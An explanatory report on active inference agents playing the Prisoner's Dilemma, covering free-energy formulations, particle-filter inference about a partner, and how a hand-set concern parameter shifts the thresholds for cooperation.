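# Cooperation from concern for others in active inference agents

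## Active inference and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts by minimising a quantity called free energy under a probabilistic model of its world. Researchers have used it to simulate reading, eye movements, navigation, addictive choice and interactions between agents. These interactions raise the older question of whether agents can cooperate because they value each other's outcomes, not only because they expect to suffer for defecting. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied this question by simulating agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They gave each agent a number that set how much its partner's outcome counted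 in its decisions, and varied that number.

The free energy principle is the claim that one can describe any system with a stable boundary between itself and its surroundings as minimising free energy. This claim is much broader than active inference, and Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *As One and Many* that active inference can serve as a model of behaviour whether or not the principle holds. The work on cooperation does not depend on the principle, because the agents are computer programs and their designers chose what the agents model and prefer.

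### The parts of the agent

In the discrete version of the theory, time moves in steps. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states, which the agent cannot see, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give the example of a heat source: the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. The agent carries a generative model, meaning a joint probability distribution over states and observations, and modellers usually specify it with four components:

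- A, the likelihood: how probable each observation is in each hidden state.
- B, the transitions: how probable each next state is, given the present state and the agent's action.
- C, the preferences: which observations the agent favours, and how strongly.
- D, the initial state: what the agent believes before it has observed anything.

Some models add a fifth component, E, for habits.

van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left arm or the right arm, and a separate location holds a cue that shows which. The hidden state combines where the agent is with where the reward is. Under A, the cue is completely reliable at the cue location and a coin flip anywhere else, and the correct arm yields the reward with probability 0.98. Under B, moves succeed, but an agent that enters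 an arm stays there. D puts equal probability on left and right. C gives weight 3 to a reward, 2 to finding nothing and 1 to a loss.

### Updating beliefs

A belief, here, is just a probability distribution. After each observation the agent revises its belief q about the hidden state by Bayes' rule:

q(sₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) × Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) q(sₜ₋₁)

The sum over possible previous states uses B to predict the current state from the old belief and the last action. The factor in front of the sum uses A to correct that prediction based on what the agent then observed. In the maze, looking at the cue once takes the agent from a probability of 0.5 for each side to certainty about which side the reward is on.

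Exact updating becomes too expensive in larger models. The agent then searches a family of simpler distributions for the one with the lowest variational free energy, F. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write it as complexity minus accuracy:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − E ln p(o | s)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and E for an average over the agent's beliefs. A good belief explains the observation well without straying further from the prior than it has to. The same quantity also splits another way:

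F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is called the "surprise" of the observation and measures how improbable the observation is under the model. It does not depend on q, so lowering F by changing q brings q closer to the true Bayesian posterior. Because a divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise.

This step is nearly trivial for Albarracin and colleagues' agents. Their model has four hidden states, one for each combination of moves in a round, and A is the identity matrix, so each agent sees exactly what both players just did. Each agent is uncertain only about its partner's next move.

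### Scoring what to do next

Variational free energy concerns observations that have already arrived. To choose an action, the agent needs a score for observations still to come, and this is the expected free energy, G. It applies to a policy π, which in this literature means a sequence of future actions. Lower is better. One common form is:

G(π) = −E KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) − E ln C(o)

The first term holds the epistemic value, or information gain: how much the agent expects the coming observations to change its beliefs about the hidden states. The second holds the pragmatic value: how well those observations match its preferences. G falls when either value rises. The other common form is:

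G(π) = E H( p(o | s) ) + KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) )

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state. The second is risk, the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tendency to avoid ambiguity with a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, because they will be able to see whether the keys are there.

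The two forms are equal. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first form combines the entropy of the predicted observations with the preference term to give the risk. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the result as a single quantity whose information term is split between risk and ambiguity in the second form.

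The maze shows the trade-off in numbers, calculated here for a single step with natural logarithms and without a constant that is the same for every action. Going to the cue brings an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. The outcome is certain to be "nothing", which has a pragmatic value of ln 2 as well, so G is −1.386. Going straight to an arm brings slightly less information, 0.595, because the outcome is only 98% reliable. Its pragmatic value is 0.549, the average of ln 3 and ln 1, so G is −1.144. The agent chooses the cue because its G is lower. (It would do so on preferences alone, since with logarithms an even gamble between weights 3 and 1 is worth less than a sure 2.) Once the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn. G is then −1.077 for the correct arm and −0.693 for staying put, so the agent goes for the reward.

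Researchers do not fully agree on how to define expected free energy (G). Champion and colleagues observe that variational free energy (F) has a clear root definition, but that the literature identifies none for G. They examine four formulations of G and two candidate roots. One root yields all four formulations, but nobody has justified it and it restricts which preferences an agent may have. The other has a justification but yields only two of the formulations. If preferences are defined over hidden states instead of observations, risk plus ambiguity is at least as large as the pragmatic-epistemic form, but not always equal to it. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) stresses that G does not bound surprise the way F does. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats discrete active inference without G.

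These disputes matter little for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the agent observes the outcome directly, states and observations coincide, ambiguity is zero, and the two versions of risk are the same.

### Preferences as probabilities

Newcomers will probably find C the oddest feature. Economists write what an agent wants as a utility function, whereas active inference modellers write it as a probability distribution over outcomes, as though the agent expected to get what it prefers. Waade and colleagues explain that this produces goal-directed behaviour because the preference distribution usually cannot change, so the agent can only bring its predictions and preferences together by acting. Champion and colleagues complain that papers use the same symbol for the preferred distribution of observations and the distribution the model predicts, although the two generally differ.

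The log-probability of an outcome under an agent's preferences serves as its utility, up to a constant. If an agent values four outcomes at 5, 3, 1 and 0, exponentiating these numbers and scaling them to sum to one gives preference probabilities of about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. Minimising the pragmatic part of G under this distribution is the same as maximising expected payoff.

Someone has to supply the preference distribution, since active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. In their three-by-three grid, agents given a new intermediate square for every step, with nearly all their preference on that square, all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents given only a final goal reached it less reliably but learned more about the grid. Concern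 about a partner likewise can affect G only if someone puts it there or builds a process that does.

Albarracin and colleagues' implementation departs from the textbook here. Their agents have C vectors, but these do not determine the reported actions. Instead, a separate module computes expected payoffs directly from the game's payoff table. G is then the negative of the expected payoff, with an information term added when the agent is learning about its partner. In the simplest runs, the agent is close to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with some noise in its choices.

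The noise comes from the last step, a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(−β G(a)) / Σ exp(−β G(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions, and β is the precision. At β = 0 the agent picks an action at random. As β grows, it favours the better-scoring action more strongly, and at infinite precision it always takes the best one. An agent that plans several steps ahead applies the same rule to whole policies, carries out only the first action of the chosen policy, and plans again at the next step.

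### The game

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. In Albarracin and colleagues' version the payoffs, with the agent's first, are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
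| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters for the payoffs are R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), S for the "sucker's payoff" of the lone cooperator (0), T for the temptation to defect alone (5) and P for the punishment of mutual defection (1). The order T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. These payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn less than two who always cooperated.

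In a single round, defection dominates, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The agent gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, defecting has an expected advantage of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, which is at least 1. A better forecast of the partner can change the size of this advantage but cannot reverse it. Curiosity does not favor cooperation either, because the agent will see the partner's move whichever action it takes.

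An active inference agent that counts only its own payoffs will therefore defect, except when noise in its choices leads it to cooperate. When q is one half, defecting has an advantage of 1.5. The softmax then makes the agent cooperate about 18% of the time at β = 1 and about once in 400 rounds at β = 4, a value that Albarracin and colleagues use in several simulations. Occasional cooperation at low precision is therefore not evidence of concern for the other player.

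A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

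This result assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff in the table, that they play once, and that nobody outside the game intervenes. Relaxing any of these assumptions can lead to cooperation. Players may cooperate out of their values, because the partner's outcome counts in their own objective; in Albarracin and colleagues' model it has a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, and the agent's own outcome has the remaining weight, 1 − λ. They may cooperate out of reciprocity, because they will meet again and the partner's later behaviour depends on their own. Or they may cooperate under enforcement, because a punishment, contract or institution makes defection less rewarding than cooperation.

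### Three meanings of empathy

The first of these routes is often called empathy, a word that covers at least three things. Cognitive empathy is predicting or inferring what another person thinks and will do, and is close to theory of mind. Affective empathy is sharing the other's feelings, as when someone winces at a stranger's injury. Empathic concern is wanting things to go well for the other. Albarracin and colleagues cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people can have one of these without the others. For example, a skilled poker player reads opponents closely to take their money, and a donor may wish good things for people whose feelings they have never shared.

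In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent predicts the probability q that its partner will cooperate. Its concern for the partner enters separately, by changing which outcomes it counts as good. The model doesn't represent shared feeling. Albarracin and colleagues call λ the "empathy parameter", but it represents only concern, and they set it by hand.

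## Predicting a partner and caring about a partner

An agent with λ = 0 cares only about itself, but predicting its partner can still lead it to cooperate in games where its best action depends on what the partner does. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting has the higher expected payoff at every q, so a better prediction doesn't change the agent's choice. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and defecting means hunting a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. The expected payoff from hunting the stag is then 2q − 1 higher than from hunting a hare, so the agent should hunt the stag when q is above 1/2.

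Active inference models before Albarracin and colleagues' mostly deal with predicting a partner. Their settings range from tasks in which both agents want the same thing to games in which the agents' interests partly conflict.

### Shared and compatible goals

In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) placed two agents at opposite ends of a maze with 21 locations, a red button and a blue button. A trial succeeds only if both agents end up at the same button. Each agent assigns probabilities to four possibilities for what the pair is doing: both press red, both press blue, the first presses red and the second blue, or the reverse. It updates these probabilities by watching where its partner walks, assuming that the partner takes an efficient route to its goal.

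In the first simulation, neither agent preferred a colour, and both initially considered "both red" and "both blue" equally likely. Over 100 runs, the agents' beliefs first diverged as they tried different guesses, then quickly converged, after which the pairs succeeded almost every time. When Maisto and colleagues switched one agent's belief to the other colour partway through a run, the pair usually needed only one or a few trials to agree again. The agents could in principle have learned to coordinate from the feedback at the end of each trial on whether they had won. To test this, Maisto and colleagues kept the feedback but removed the information that a partner's position gives about its goal. Success fell drastically and the agents kept switching between colours, so most of the coordination came from inferring the partner's goal from its movements.

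In the second simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that only red would count. The leader's shortest route to the red button takes three moves through a central corridor that also leads to the blue button, so the follower can't tell which button the leader is heading for until the last move. A route around the edge takes five moves but shows the follower from the start that the leader is heading for red. Leaders mostly took the long route in early trials, but by about the tenth trial the short one was more likely. When Maisto and colleagues removed the information term from the expected free energy, leaders took the long route less often and the pairs took longer to align.

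The leader has reason to walk further to make itself understood, even without a separate concern for the follower. It wins only if both press red, and its model includes the follower's half of the task, which starts with even odds on "both red" and "I press red, the follower presses blue". By resolving the follower's doubt, the leader reduces its own uncertainty about the outcome and improves its chance of winning. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive and mixed situations to future work.

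Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, dropped the assumption that the agents share a goal or a model of the world. Their agent keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner, so it can represent a partner who is mistaken. To plan, it first predicts the partner's probable move from the partner's presumed beliefs and goals. It then updates its own beliefs about the world as if the partner had made that move, and scores its own possible moves by its own preferences. Finally, it considers what each agent would observe next and repeats the process for the next time step. It uses the partner's preferences only to predict the partner's move.

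They tested this on a three-by-three grid, pairing an agent that had theory of mind with one that did not. In one task the agents had to swap corners, and the shortest path for both ran through the centre, where they would get permanently stuck if they met. When neither agent had theory of mind, both headed for the centre and got stuck. The agent with theory of mind expected its partner to be there and went around. In the other task both agents knew where one apple was, and more apples could appear elsewhere. Two agents without theory of mind went for the same apple, and one got nothing. The agent with theory of mind searched another cell and found an apple there, so both agents ate.

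In both tasks the better predictor gives way, while its partner takes the direct route. Self-interest explains this completely, because the agent expected to get stuck in one task and to lose the race in the other. In the apple task the agents do compete for the known apple, but there could be another on the grid. If there had been only one apple, predicting the partner might have saved a wasted trip, but it couldn't have fed both agents. The evidence is also thin, because Pitliya and colleagues present illustrative runs without statistics over many repetitions, gave the agent its partner's goals in advance, and describe the goals they tested as "somewhat complementary".

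### Partly conflicting interests

In a trust game, one player can give money to another, the money grows on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. Both can gain, but the recipient gives up whatever it returns. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014) simulated a game of this kind with agents that infer each other's traits. A partner's trait, such as being cooperative, is a fixed hidden state that probabilistically influences the partner's behaviour. The inference is hard because the same event can have several explanations. For example, a partner who gives nothing may be unkind or may think badly of the agent. The agents therefore revise beliefs about themselves as well as their partners, which Moutoussis and colleagues use to explain self-serving biases.

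The agents in this model want more than money, although the model is sometimes grouped with work on pure prediction. Moutoussis and colleagues build "preferences of self and others" into the agents' prior beliefs, giving the example of someone who would prefer to be fair and to deal with fair people. Such an agent might treat its partner well even when it could safely keep everything, so any generosity it shows cannot be attributed to prediction alone. A wish to be fair still differs from λ, because it is a preference about the kind of exchange one takes part in and need not rise and fall with the partner's payoff.

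Research on human players has measured predicting a partner and caring about a partner separately. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* classified 195 pairs of people in a repeated trust game by two parameters estimated from the money they exchanged: their sensitivity to unfair splits and how deeply they modelled the interaction with their partner.

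*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) is a clearer case, because each agent scores outcomes only by its own payoffs and doesn't know the others' payoffs. Each agent's expected free energy also includes terms for information. The agent holds a separate belief about how likely each other player is to cooperate and updates it after every round. Every 18 to 30 rounds, it also revises its model of how the players' behaviour changes. The paper defines the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in its main experiments two or three agents played 500 rounds of Chicken followed by 500 rounds of a Stag Hunt, with 50 runs for each condition.

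In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each does best by holding course (defecting) while the other swerves (cooperates), but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In all but one of the two-player runs, the agents settled into one defecting and the other cooperating. In every three-player run, one defected and two cooperated. The cooperators had learned to expect a defector, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Prediction therefore helped the agents avoid the crash, but the defector got the larger payoff.

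The Stag Hunt results varied with the rules. For each version, the table gives the predicted probability that each other player cooperates above which a self-interested agent earns more by cooperating. These thresholds were calculated for this report from the payoffs, leaving out the information terms and assuming that the other players cooperate independently with the same probability.

| Version of the Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays if q is above | Where the runs of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ended |
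|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.50 | Mostly in cooperation |
| Three players, two needed for the stag | 0.19 | All in cooperation |
| Three players, all needed | 0.71 | All in defection |
| Three players, all needed, no bonus for lone defection | 0.58 | Mostly in defection |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that all three agents cooperate when the hunt needs two, and none when it needs three. The thresholds make this less surprising, because the groups came from Chicken with two cooperators and one defector, so each cooperator had seen one partner cooperate and the other defect. That is enough reason to cooperate if the hunt needs only one partner's help, but not if it needs both. When groups played the two-hunter version before the three-hunter version, they moved towards cooperation in the second game too, because by then each agent expected the others to cooperate.

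A history of good behaviour can therefore produce cooperation without any concern for others in games that have such a threshold, but the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have one. With the payoffs that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list for it (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating at every value of q, so the forecast makes no difference to a self-interested agent choosing for a single round. Repeating the game can give an agent a reason to cooperate if the agent learns how its own moves affect later rounds, as in a model by Demekas, Heins and Klein.

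### How an agent learns about its partner

Albarracin and colleagues needed agents that predict well in order to find out what prediction adds to concern. Their agents do this with a particle filter, a method that represents uncertainty by a large set of guesses, called particles, and shifts weight towards the guesses that explain the data. Each particle describes one possible partner with four numbers:

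- α, the cooperation bias: how inclined the partner is to cooperate regardless of what has happened.
- ρ, the reciprocity: how strongly the partner responds to the history of play.
- β, the precision: how consistently the partner follows its inclinations.
- λⱼ, the partner's own empathy parameter. (The subscript j marks the partner, and λᵢ is the agent's own.)

From these numbers, particle k gives a probability that the partner will cooperate in the next round, after history h:

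P(C | h, θₖ) = σ( βₖ × ( αₖ + ρₖ f(h) + shift(λⱼ,ₖ) ) )

Here θₖ is the particle's four numbers, f(h) condenses the history into one number, and the shift converts the partner's concern into an extra inclination to cooperate. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability, mapping 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0.

All particles start with equal weight. After each round, the agent multiplies each particle's weight by the probability it gave to the partner's actual move, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule applied to a list of guesses. The learned forecast is the weighted average of the particles' predictions.

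A forecast can change quickly, as in this example of a filter with only two particles. Both have a precision of 2 and no reciprocity or shift, and their biases are 1 and −1. The first expects cooperation with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12, so the initial forecast is 0.50. If the partner cooperates once, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 and the forecast rises to 0.79. After a second cooperation, the first particle holds 98% of the weight and the forecast is 0.87.

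Early on, a real filter has seen too little to be trusted. The agent therefore also has a default forecast, which treats the partner as a noisy decision-maker who picks whichever action scores better for it, given how the agent has behaved so far. A gate mixes the two:

q = r × q(learned) + (1 − r) × q(default)

The reliability r runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how concentrated the particle weights are. When the weights are nearly equal, the agent relies on the default, and it relies more on what it has learned as a few particles come to dominate. But if no particle resembles the partner, the weight will still collect on the least bad one, and the agent will rely on a poor forecast.

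Learning λⱼ poses another problem. The formula above adds the bias to the shift from λⱼ, so a particle with a strong bias and little concern can make exactly the same predictions as one with a weak bias and much concern. The agent cannot distinguish between two such particles by watching its partner's moves, however many it sees. It can learn that its partner cooperates, but whether it concludes that the partner does so out of concern depends on which combinations the designers put into the initial set of particles. The learning curves that Albarracin and colleagues show cover α, ρ and β. The estimated bias settled at a strongly positive value against a partner with λⱼ = 0.7 and became negative against one with λⱼ = 0.1, with uncertainty shrinking in both cases.

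### The value of information about a partner

The particle filter also supplies the information term in the expected free energy. For an action a, it is the amount by which the agent expects the partner's next move to change its beliefs about the partner:

G(information) = −E KL( p(θⱼ | next move, h) ‖ p(θⱼ | h) )

In the example with two particles, the expected gain is 0.33 before the first round and 0.03 after two cooperations, so the incentive to explore fades quickly as the agent becomes more certain about its partner. How much the partner cares, λⱼ, is one of the four numbers in θⱼ, so learning about it counts as information just as learning about the other three does.

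The agent sees its partner's move whichever action it takes, so curiosity gives it little reason to cooperate in a single round. The partner's next move has only two possible values, so observing it provides at most ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of information, while a cooperator gives up a payoff of at least 1. Cooperation would therefore score worse even if it brought all the available information and defection brought none. Albarracin and colleagues have not measured how much the information term contributes to behaviour, which they say would take a separate experiment with the term switched off.

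### Separating prediction from concern

To compare prediction with concern, Albarracin and colleagues tested three agents built on the same architecture. The self-interested agent had λ = 0 and no partner inference. The second agent, which they call "ToM-only", also had λ = 0 but used partner inference. The empathic agent used partner inference and had λ = 0.6. Each type played against a copy of itself for 100 rounds, looking one round ahead. The results are averages over 25 random seeds.

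| Both agents are | λ | Partner inference | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | Off | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| ToM-only | 0 | On | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Empathic | 0.6 | On | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Adding partner inference to a self-interested agent produced no mutual cooperation. Adding concern to an agent that already had partner inference produced it in 95% of rounds. (When the empathic agent met either of the other types, it went on cooperating while its partner defected.)

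Since defection dominates at λ = 0, the result for the two self-interested types mainly confirms that the program matches the algebra. Noise in the softmax explains the small difference in mutual defection. An agent that has learned to expect defection gains only 1 by defecting, compared with 2 against a cooperator, and noise overrides a smaller gain more often. At β = 4, an agent that is sure its partner will defect cooperates by accident in about 1.8% of rounds, so two such agents would both defect in about 96% of them.

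The comparison lacks a fourth agent, one with concern but no partner inference, but another of their simulations tests this kind of agent. Pairs that shared λ = 0.7 and used only the default forecast cooperated mutually in 99.7% of rounds, compared with 99.1% for pairs with partner inference. At that level of concern, learning about the partner makes practically no difference. Even without partner inference, the agents had the default forecast, so the simulations don't show how concern would affect an agent with no model of its partner.

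### What learning adds near the boundary

Between these extremes, learning does have an effect. Albarracin and colleagues fixed the partner at λⱼ = 0.7, which makes it a reliable cooperator, and varied the agent's own concern:

| Agent's own λᵢ | Mutual cooperation, default forecast | Mutual cooperation, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 52.8% |

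When the agent's own concern, λᵢ, was 0.5 or higher, cooperation was close to its maximum whether or not the agent learned about its partner. Learning raised cooperation by at most about six percentage points, whereas raising λᵢ from 0.3 to 0.4 added at least 35. An agent with little concern for its partner still mostly defects after learning that the partner is kind.

Partner inference had a larger effect when both agents had the same moderate concern. At λ = 0.4 on both sides, mutual cooperation was 28.5% without partner inference and 53.0% with it. The six-point effect measured against a partner fixed at 0.7 is therefore not a reliable general estimate.

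The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported the opposite effect, with learning slightly reducing mutual cooperation from 45.0% to 43.2% at λᵢ = 0.2 and from 87.0% to 85.6% at λᵢ = 0.3. Albarracin and colleagues explained that an agent which recognises a reliable cooperator also sees more clearly how much it could gain by defecting. The revised simulations replaced these figures, but the reasoning is sound within limits, because defecting against a cooperator does gain more than defecting against a defector.

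The payoffs at λᵢ = 0.4 suggest why learning helps in the revised version. Against a cooperator, the agent's weighted score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3 for cooperating and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 and defecting scores 1. An agent with this much concern is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner cooperates, and prefers to cooperate when its partner defects. How learning changes its behaviour depends on what it believed before.

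Albarracin and colleagues report an optimistic and somewhat odd default forecast for their analysis of equally empathic pairs. It gives the partner a 0.881 probability of cooperating if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if the agent defects, which tilts the agent towards defection. Learning probably removes this tilt. An agent with λᵢ = 0.4 should then cooperate about half the time with a partner that nearly always cooperates, and the reported figure is 52.8%. When both agents have λ = 0.4, each learns that the other cooperates less often than the default forecast predicted, which makes defecting less tempting. A rough calculation at β = 4, ignoring the information term, suggests that each agent cooperates about 74% of the time once its forecast is accurate. If their choices are independent, both cooperate in about 55% of rounds, close to the 53.0% in the simulation.

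On this reading, learning raised cooperation in the revised model because it corrected a particular default forecast. With a more pessimistic default, learning could have lowered cooperation, since an agent that expects defection and then finds that its partner cooperates has more to gain from defecting than it had thought.

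## How much concern is needed for cooperation

With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate needs a λ above 0.4 for cooperating to be the better choice. If it expects its partner to defect, a λ above 0.2 is enough. Albarracin and colleagues report thresholds from about 0.20 to 0.45. Most of that spread comes from differences in what their agents expected their partners to do.

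Both numbers follow from one formula. Let p be the chance, in the agent's forecast, that the partner cooperates (written q above). An agent that cooperates expects to earn 3p, and expects its partner to earn 3p + 5(1 − p). An agent that defects expects 5p + (1 − p) for itself and 1 − p for its partner. Weighting the agent's payoff by 1 − λ and the partner's by λ gives these scores:

- Cooperating: 3p + 5λ(1 − p)
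- Defecting: 5p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)

Subtracting the score for defecting from the score for cooperating cancels every term that contains both λ and p, and leaves:

gain from cooperating = 5λ − p − 1

The agent is indifferent when this is zero, at λ = (1 + p)/5. (The formula leaves out the information term, which is small once the agent knows its partner.)

A higher p lowers the gain because cooperating with a cooperator reduces the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, whereas cooperating with a defector reduces the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4. The agent therefore needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator.

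### The transformed game

Another way to see this is to rewrite the payoff table with the partner's outcomes already counted in. Mutual cooperation still scores 3 and mutual defection still scores 1, because both players get the same. The other two outcomes change with λ:

| Outcome for the agent | Score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
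| Lone cooperation | 5λ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Lone defection | 5 − 5λ | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists classify games like this by the order of the four payoffs, and *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) lists the orders. Below λ = 0.2, concern makes defecting less attractive, but the payoffs are still in the order of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection dominates.

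When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the outcomes are ranked as in Chicken, also called Snowdrift. Lone defection scores highest, followed by mutual cooperation, lone cooperation and mutual defection. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. If both players have the same λ in this range, the game has two equilibria in which one cooperates and the other defects, and a mixed equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 5λ − 1, the value of p at which the gain is zero. At λ = 0.3 this probability is one half, so if the players choose independently, both cooperate in a quarter of rounds.

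Above λ = 0.4, cooperation dominates, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the agent ranks the outcomes as in the Harmony game, where cooperating serves both self-interest and the common interest. Above 0.5 it scores lone cooperation higher than lone defection, and above 0.6 higher even than mutual cooperation. At λ = 0.7, its favourite outcome is therefore the one in which it gets nothing and its partner gets 5. This makes no difference between two such agents, since both cooperate anyway, but it matters a great deal when the partner cares less.

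### Thresholds for other payoffs

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, use the same weighted sum of payoffs and derive the thresholds for any symmetric game with two players and two actions:

- Cooperating with a defector is the better choice when λ > (P − S)/(T − S).
- Cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice when λ > (T − R)/(T − S).

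With the payoffs used here, the two thresholds are 1/5 and 2/5. Salahshour and Couzin assume that players know each other's level of altruism and always play an equilibrium of the game, given how they value its outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues' agents have to forecast their partner's move, and the point between the two thresholds at which an agent switches depends on this forecast.

Behaviour between the thresholds depends on which is lower. In the present game the threshold for defectors is lower, so an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Salahshour and Couzin call such players "conditional defectors" and compare them to people in economic experiments who punish cooperators. If the order is reversed, a player in the middle range cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which is much closer to how most people think of decent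 behaviour. Raising R to 4 and P to 2 reverses the order. The thresholds become 0.4 for defectors and 0.2 for cooperators, and the middle range is a Stag Hunt instead of a game of Chicken. The underlying game is a Prisoner's Dilemma before and after the change. So moderately concerned agents behave strangely here because of the particular payoffs, and this is not a general feature of concern for others.

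For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, λ has to reach (T − R)/(T − S) whichever threshold is lower. (The "selfishness level" of a game measures something similar on another scale.)

### Pairs with equal concern

Albarracin and colleagues simulated pairs of agents that shared the same λ, looked one round ahead and had a precision of 4. The table gives the share of rounds in which both cooperated, with and without partner inference. The calculated columns are this report's own arithmetic.

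| λ of both agents | With inference, simulated | With inference, calculated | Without inference, simulated | Without inference, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.55 | 0.285 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.83 | 0.829 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Both simulated columns rise steeply between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, as the regimes would suggest, but noise in the agents' choices smooths out the jump expected at 0.4. At λ = 0.5, an agent gains only about 0.6 by cooperating with a partner that usually cooperates, so it still defects in about 9% of rounds, and both agents cooperate in about 83%.

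The calculation for agents with partner inference extends the earlier estimate for λ = 0.4. If two identical agents forecast each other accurately, each cooperates at the rate p that the other predicts, so p must satisfy p = σ(4(5λ − 1 − p)), where σ is the logistic function. If they also choose independently, both cooperate in a share p² of rounds. At λ = 0.3, p = 0.5 and p² = 0.25, somewhat above the simulated 0.195. One possible reason is that choices in a game of Chicken are not independent. If one agent happens to cooperate more for a while, the other has more reason to defect.

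Without partner inference, the agents rely on the default forecast, in which the partner cooperates with probability 0.881 if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if it defects. These probabilities are the logistic of 2 and of 6. They match exactly those of a partner with λ = 0.5 and a precision of 4, which would gain 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1.5 by cooperating with a defector. The default forecast therefore seems to use λ = 0.5 for every partner. The calculated column is based on this and on the assumption that the forecast depends on how often the agent has cooperated so far.

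This would explain why partner inference makes no difference at λ = 0.5, where both simulated figures are 0.829. The default forecast is already accurate at that value, so the agents have nothing to correct. Below 0.5, the forecast is too optimistic about the partner, which makes defecting more attractive. At 0.7, it is slightly too pessimistic, and the agents cooperate slightly more without inference than with it.

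### The point of steepest change

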